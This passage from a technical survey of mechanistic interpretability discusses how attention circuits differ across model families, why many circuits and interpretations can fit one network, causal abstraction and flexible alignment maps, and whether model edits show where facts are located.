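| Gemma 2 9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 30% |

Llama 3 8B is more concentrated than two of the Qwen models by this measure. The gap between its strongest and second-strongest heads is also larger than in any other model. Only Gemma 2 9B has a clearly flat distribution, although the share in Qwen2.5 7B is nearly as low.

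Bhardia and colleagues have better evidence that the families differ in where the answer first appears. In the Qwen models, the residual stream first clearly separated "yes" questions from "no" questions immediately after the layer with the strongest head. In Llama 3 8B, the separation was visible by layer 13, before the strongest head in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, it began around layer 18, before the strongest head in layer 25. The strongest heads in Llama and Gemma probably reinforce an answer that earlier components have started to form.

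The cause of this difference is unclear because the Llama and Gemma models had additional training to follow instructions and are larger than all the Qwen models. Testing versions of each family with and without that training would help separate its effect from that of family. The experiment does show that high accuracy on a task is a poor guide to how a model carries it out.

The evidence for each factor is as follows, with confidence given for the direction of the effect:

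| Factor | Direction of effect | Kind of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two heads per task | Each task gets separate heads | Controlled, in a one-layer model with two tasks | Moderate there, low for language models |
| More than two heads in total, but fewer than two per task | Heads serve several tasks at once | Controlled, but a single case | Moderate there, low for language models |
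| L2 penalty on factored matrices | Fewer directions per head, and a lower cost for merging heads that attend alike | Mathematical argument | High for the mathematics, low for its effect in trained models |
| Most weights fixed at zero | Much smaller circuits | Controlled, with prediction error matched | High for sparse models, low as an account of dense ones |
| Random starting point | Changes which heads form the circuit, with less effect on their number | Controlled, six training runs | High for the location, low for the number |
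| Longer training | Heads swap roles, with no consistent change in circuit size | Observed over training in one model family | Moderate |
| More parameters | Larger circuits on some tasks, but no steady rise for induction | Correlation across a few models | Low |
| More attention heads | More edges in copying circuits | Comparison of two models | Low |
| Model family | Changes how concentrated the circuit is and where the answer appears | Comparison of models that also differ in size and training | Low |

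## What does finding the location show about how the algorithm is implemented?

Finding the attention heads that carry out a task is not enough to show how they do it. If a few heads are enough for copying, and copying stops without them, researchers often conclude that the model copies in the way their diagram of those heads describes. That would follow if only one circuit, with one interpretation, could pass these tests. But in networks small enough to check exhaustively, many circuits and interpretations pass.

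### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compute Boolean functions. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and no attention heads.

They tried both of the usual strategies for explaining the network. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second is to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network with interchange interventions. They tried two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates, and both matched the network perfectly. Together they fitted it in 159 different ways.

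The same activations can support two interpretations. In a hypothetical network, two neurons compute a = 1 + x₁ − x₂ and b = 1 + x₂ − x₁, and the interpretation depends on how high a researcher decides an activation must be to count as "on".

| Inputs | a | b | On/off if the cut-off is 1.5 | On/off if the cut-off is 0.5 | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | off, off | on, on | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | off, on | off, on | 1 |
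| 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | on, off | on, off | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | off, off | on, on | 0 |

The two cut-offs give different algorithms that both fit every row. With the higher cut-off, the output is 1 when either neuron is on, while with the lower one it is 1 unless both are on.

An intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. Suppose the rest of the network outputs 1 only if a or b exceeds 1. Suppose also that, on the input 0, 0, we replace a with its value on the input 0, 1, which is 0. The algorithm with the lower cut-off predicts an output of 1, because a has switched off, while the one with the higher cut-off predicts 0. Neither neuron exceeds 1, so the network outputs 0, which rules out the lower cut-off. In the network that Méloux and colleagues trained, however, two algorithms were consistent with every intervention of this kind.

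The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training the same network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions, perhaps because each function then had a smaller share of the network. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

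These counts probably exaggerate the problem for attention circuits. The circuit test checks only sufficiency, so a working circuit with a harmless extra connection can count as another circuit. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so few experiments can rule out a wrong interpretation. Copying works on thousands of tokens in many arrangements, which allows far more tests, but a transformer also has far more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

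Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Some explanations don't compete because they describe different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that run it, so "the model copies" and "head 5.5 copies" can both be true. But the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted do compete, because each assigns the same job to different gates or neurons. A claim that copying takes place in certain heads competes in the same way with claims that it takes place elsewhere.

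### Accurate models with different attention patterns

Separately trained models can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines this using bounded Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. After "[", for example, the only valid closing bracket is "]". The obvious method is to keep a stack of open brackets, and an attention head could imitate a stack by attending to the most recent unclosed bracket.

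A head can also solve the task while attending equally to every position. Suppose the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth. Each opening bracket then contributes a vector v for its type and depth, and each closing bracket contributes the opposite of its partner's vector. For "[", the sum is

v("[", depth 1) + v("(", depth 2) − v("(", depth 2) = v("[", depth 1)

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can handle bracket sequences of any length. In their construction, matched brackets cancel and only the open ones remain. If several are open, an MLP block can pick out the deepest. Models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform exceeded 99 per cent accuracy.

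Attention can take many other forms as long as matched pairs cancel. A head could give an opening bracket 0.3 of its attention and its partner 0.1 if the partner's vector is three times as long. The ratio between the two weights must be the same for every current token, but the overall pattern needn't resemble a stack.

Ordinary training produced this variety. The models had two layers of one head each, and all predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy on sequences like those in training. Wen and colleagues compared the attention patterns of models with different random starting points by summing the squared differences. The average difference was 2.27 for models without position information and 2.20 for models with it, not far below the 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they restricted the first layer to outputting each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to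 0.24.

Some of this variety may come from imperfect solutions. The models were much less accurate on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times longer than those in training, which means many of them had not learned the general algorithm. Accuracy on long sequences improved when training included a penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel.

Wen and colleagues criticise methods that examine one component in isolation, and they say this criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits. They also prove that two transformers can compute different functions and still have an identical weight matrix in the same place. An attention map that shows a head attending to the right position for induction is therefore only a reason to suspect an induction head. The researcher still has to test what the head reads, what it writes and what later layers do with its output.

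### Why two searches find different circuits

Within a single model, two searches can find different circuits for three reasons. The search may be unstable, one computation may contain several minimal circuits, or the model may have several working routes. In these invented cases, the model predicts "lantern" if its logit gains at least 5 points:

- Unstable search: one route adds 8 points. Dozens of other edges add almost nothing, and the choice of prompts determines which of them the search keeps.
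- Several minimal circuits: five edges add 2 points each. Any three of them reach 6, so there are ten minimal circuits, although the intact model uses all five edges together.
- Several routes: the usual induction circuit adds 6 points by tagging "lantern" with its predecessor. The alternative circuit described earlier, which passes on the position of the first "maple", adds another 6.

Two experiments can tell these cases apart. The first takes two circuits found by separate searches and removes from the full model every edge that appears in only one of them. If the search was unstable, copying survives because the edges that matter are in both circuits. If there are several minimal circuits, one search might have found edges 1, 2 and 3 and the other edges 3, 4 and 5. Removing edges 1, 2, 4 and 5 leaves only edge 3, with 2 points, so copying fails. If there are two separate routes, the experiment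 removes both, and copying fails too.

The second experiment combines half of each of two minimal circuits. This hybrid works, with edges 1, 3 and 4 still adding 6 points. Combining two routes fails because a head that needs the position of the first "maple" can't use a tag on "lantern".

| Reason the circuits differ | Both lists removed from the full model | Hybrid of the two circuits |
|---|---|---|
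| Unstable search | Copying survives | Works if it includes the shared route |
| Several minimal circuits | Copying fails | Works |
| Several routes | Copying fails | Fails |

The first experiment should hold later heads at their normal outputs, so that the Hydra effect cannot hide the loss.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences between prompts decide which of two interchangeable edges their search removes first. If so, repeated searches would produce several minimal circuits or expose several routes. But the edges that most of their searches shared produced nearly all of the behaviour in the larger models, so many of the remaining edges were probably noise. A second route could still exist, because the search may remove the same one of two interchangeable routes every time.

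They compare the result to degeneracy in biology. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally used this term in 2001 for different structures that perform the same function, as opposed to redundancy, where the structures are copies of each other. Different structures are likely to behave differently under some conditions, so a further test is to look for inputs on which two routes should give different answers. The docstring study did this to separate counting from matching.

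### What it means to implement an algorithm

Causal abstraction gives a precise account of implementation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as two systems of variables, in each of which a change to one variable can affect others. The network implements the algorithm if some translation between their states makes this true for every permitted change:

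translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change

For a network to implement an algorithm, changing the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. Interchange interventions are one way to test this.

One example is a network with four inputs that checks whether "x₁ equals x₂" and "x₃ equals x₄" are both true or both false. Two of its neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are equal, both neurons output zero. If they differ, one neuron's output is positive. The variable "x₁ equals x₂" is therefore located in the pair of neurons rather than in either one alone.

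The hard part is deciding which translations to allow. If every translation is allowed, almost any physical system implements almost any computation, a problem philosophers have faced for decades. Another example from the same paper shows how a translation can change the apparent algorithm. Let B₁ and B₂ be the two comparisons, and let D be the final answer, which is true when B₁ and B₂ agree. A second system computes B₁ but has no variable for B₂. It computes D directly from all four inputs and copies D to the output.

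But B₁ and D together determine B₂, so we can relabel the system's two internal variables as B₁ and B₂. The system then appears to make two comparisons and combine them. However, to intervene and set B₂ to "true", we have to set D to B₁'s current value, so the translation itself does part of the computation. Geiger and colleagues treat the two descriptions as different ways to divide up one system, depending on which changes we count as basic. They suggest judging translations by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the translation between two such systems is not unique, and it compares circuits through more abstract representations.

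### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that supports this worry. If the translation can be any one-to-one map of a layer's activations, then under certain assumptions, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The most important assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it. The network also needs enough layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

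In the theorem, the network matches the algorithm because the map can be complicated enough to run the algorithm itself. If the activations preserve the whole input, the map can recover that input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that an optimiser can find flexible non-linear maps that fit a proposed algorithm to a model. They used the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. With these maps, interchange interventions gave the predicted answer every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The algorithm could also be made to fit the two smallest models after training, although they cannot do the task.

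Flexible maps can also remove evidence of where a variable is located. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the comparison variables are located early. The difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. A linear map can only rotate or stretch the activations, so it is less able to carry out an algorithm of its own. In Pythia 410M, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as expected if the maps describe the model. However, their success sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

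Requiring a map to work on new inputs is another restriction. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on others, it failed. They suggest that generalisation should be central to such tests. For copying, a map fitted on some words should also work on other words, and on digits if the claim covers digits.

Even linear maps can sometimes mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) shows that a learned direction can connect two signals that the model does not connect. Suppose a model stores a subject's gender as one value and whether the subject is singular or plural as another. It uses only the second value to choose between "is" and "are", and a positive value gives "are".

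| State | Gender | Number | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −2 | −1 | is |
| "The woman" | 2 | −1 | is |
| "The man" after a swap along the diagonal | 0 | 1 | are |

The swap replaces only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal between the gender and number axes. The two subjects differ by 4 in gender and 0 in number, and the part of that difference along the diagonal is 2 in each coordinate, so the swap adds 2 to both gender and number. Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it to do so. A complete test would expose this invented case, because "the woman" still gets "is" when nothing is swapped. But Sutter and Yao's team report that distributed alignment search found such false features in two tasks, verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

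Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a related illusion, in which a swap works through a pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues replied that this is not necessarily a fault, because the intervention still predicts and controls behaviour. That reply is reasonable if the aim is control, but it does not help someone who wants to know which pathway the model normally uses.

Attention circuits have an advantage here because researchers can test some claims about them without fitting a map, so no optimiser can supply a missing part of the algorithm. For example, they can multiply the weight matrices of the previous-token head and the induction head to check that the first feeds the second's key, and then swap the previous-token head's actual output between inputs.

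### Does a successful edit reveal a location?

Two studies of larger comparison models cast doubt on using edits to support claims about location, as researchers often do. By this reasoning, if changing one layer makes the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, that layer is a good candidate for where the model stores the tower's location.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that the model could state correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored the clean MLP outputs a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then edited a single MLP layer so that the model would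 give a false answer instead.

Tracing barely helped in choosing where to edit. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Tracing may have predicted the success of edits poorly partly because the edits were so powerful. Their average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But tracing was also a poor predictor of whether an edit carried over to paraphrases or left similar facts unchanged.

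Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In the closest version, they trained the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt. Even then, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variance.

In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the output, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit in one layer may override information that the model stores in several others. Their results therefore count more against using edits to confirm a location than against the location itself.

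*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, more optimistically, that some ways of locating a fact are better guides than others. Methods that trace effects on the output tend to pick components that turn a fact into the required form of answer. An edit there can fail when the question takes another form, and further training can undo it. Edits to the components where the model first looks up the fact were more robust. If this is right, whether an edit survives rephrasing and further training is better evidence of the fact's location than whether it works at first.

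In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether truthfulness is located in particular attention heads. An earlier study had picked 16 of the 1,024 heads in a seven-billion-parameter model because their outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch first applied the same simple edit to 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect, and editing the original 16 worked significantly better, which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

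They then used an optimiser to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads this way worked about as well as training all the heads' output weights, but editing the random heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, editing any one of five was as effective as the full training, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

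The chosen heads had an advantage under the simple edit partly because the researchers used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. The chosen heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests, where the model scores fixed answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch think this might reflect information stored in the model rather than what it writes, but they do not regard it as firm evidence of location.

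The single-head edits are also less local than they sound. An edit can write only through the selected head, but a learned formula sets the edit's strength from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can respond to information that the selected head never carried. To edit one head, the optimiser adjusts 4,096 parameters for reading those outputs and 128 for writing.

Successful edits and flexible maps share a weakness as evidence, because an optimiser can add something that the model lacked. The more numbers the optimiser can adjust, the less we can infer from its success about the location it changed. Replacing a head's output with its output on another input leaves nothing to adjust, so correctly predicting the effect of that replacement is more informative. When fitting is unavoidable, researchers can run the same procedure on random locations and on an untrained model,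 and count only the improvement over those controls.

### From "matters here" to "implements this step"

Claims about a circuit differ in how much they assert, and each needs its own test. These are the claims that a researcher might make about copying, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The head matters here | Replace its output with its output on another input, and do the same to random heads | The replacement may disturb later layers for reasons unrelated to copying |
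| The head is necessary | Remove it from the full model while holding possible backups at their normal outputs | The head may only supply something that another head needs |
| The circuit is sufficient | Ablate every edge outside it, and check individual prompts as well as the average | The model may have another route |
| The circuit is specific to copying | Remove it and test another task, then remove the other task's circuit and test copying | The circuit may copy by a different algorithm |
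| The head carries this variable | Swap the variable between inputs and predict the new output, using tokens that played no part in choosing the head | The model may not normally use the signal in this way |
| The head implements this step | Change what the step reads and what it passes on separately, and compare the results with the predictions of rival algorithms | Other heads may implement the same step |

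The test for specificity is a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to separate functions of the brain. Removing the copying circuit must harm only copying, and removing another task's circuit must harm only that task. Both results are needed because copying may simply be more fragile than the other task, which could explain the first result but not the second.

The claims do not form a strict sequence, since a head with a duplicate can implement a step without being necessary.

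To test the strongest claim on "maple lantern river cold maple", a researcher could move the tag "preceded by maple" from "lantern" to "river" without changing the words. The induction head should then attend to "river", and the model should predict "river", which is wrong for the original text. A head that always attends three positions back would also copy correctly on unaltered sequences of this length, but moving the tag would not affect it.

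The other half of the test leaves the tags in place and replaces only what the head reads at "lantern" with what it would read at "river". Attention should stay on "lantern" while the prediction changes to "river". Success in both halves would show that the QK circuit does the matching and the OV circuit does the copying. To claim that the same head implements the step for digits, the researcher would have to repeat both changes on "7 3 9 1 7" without refitting anything.
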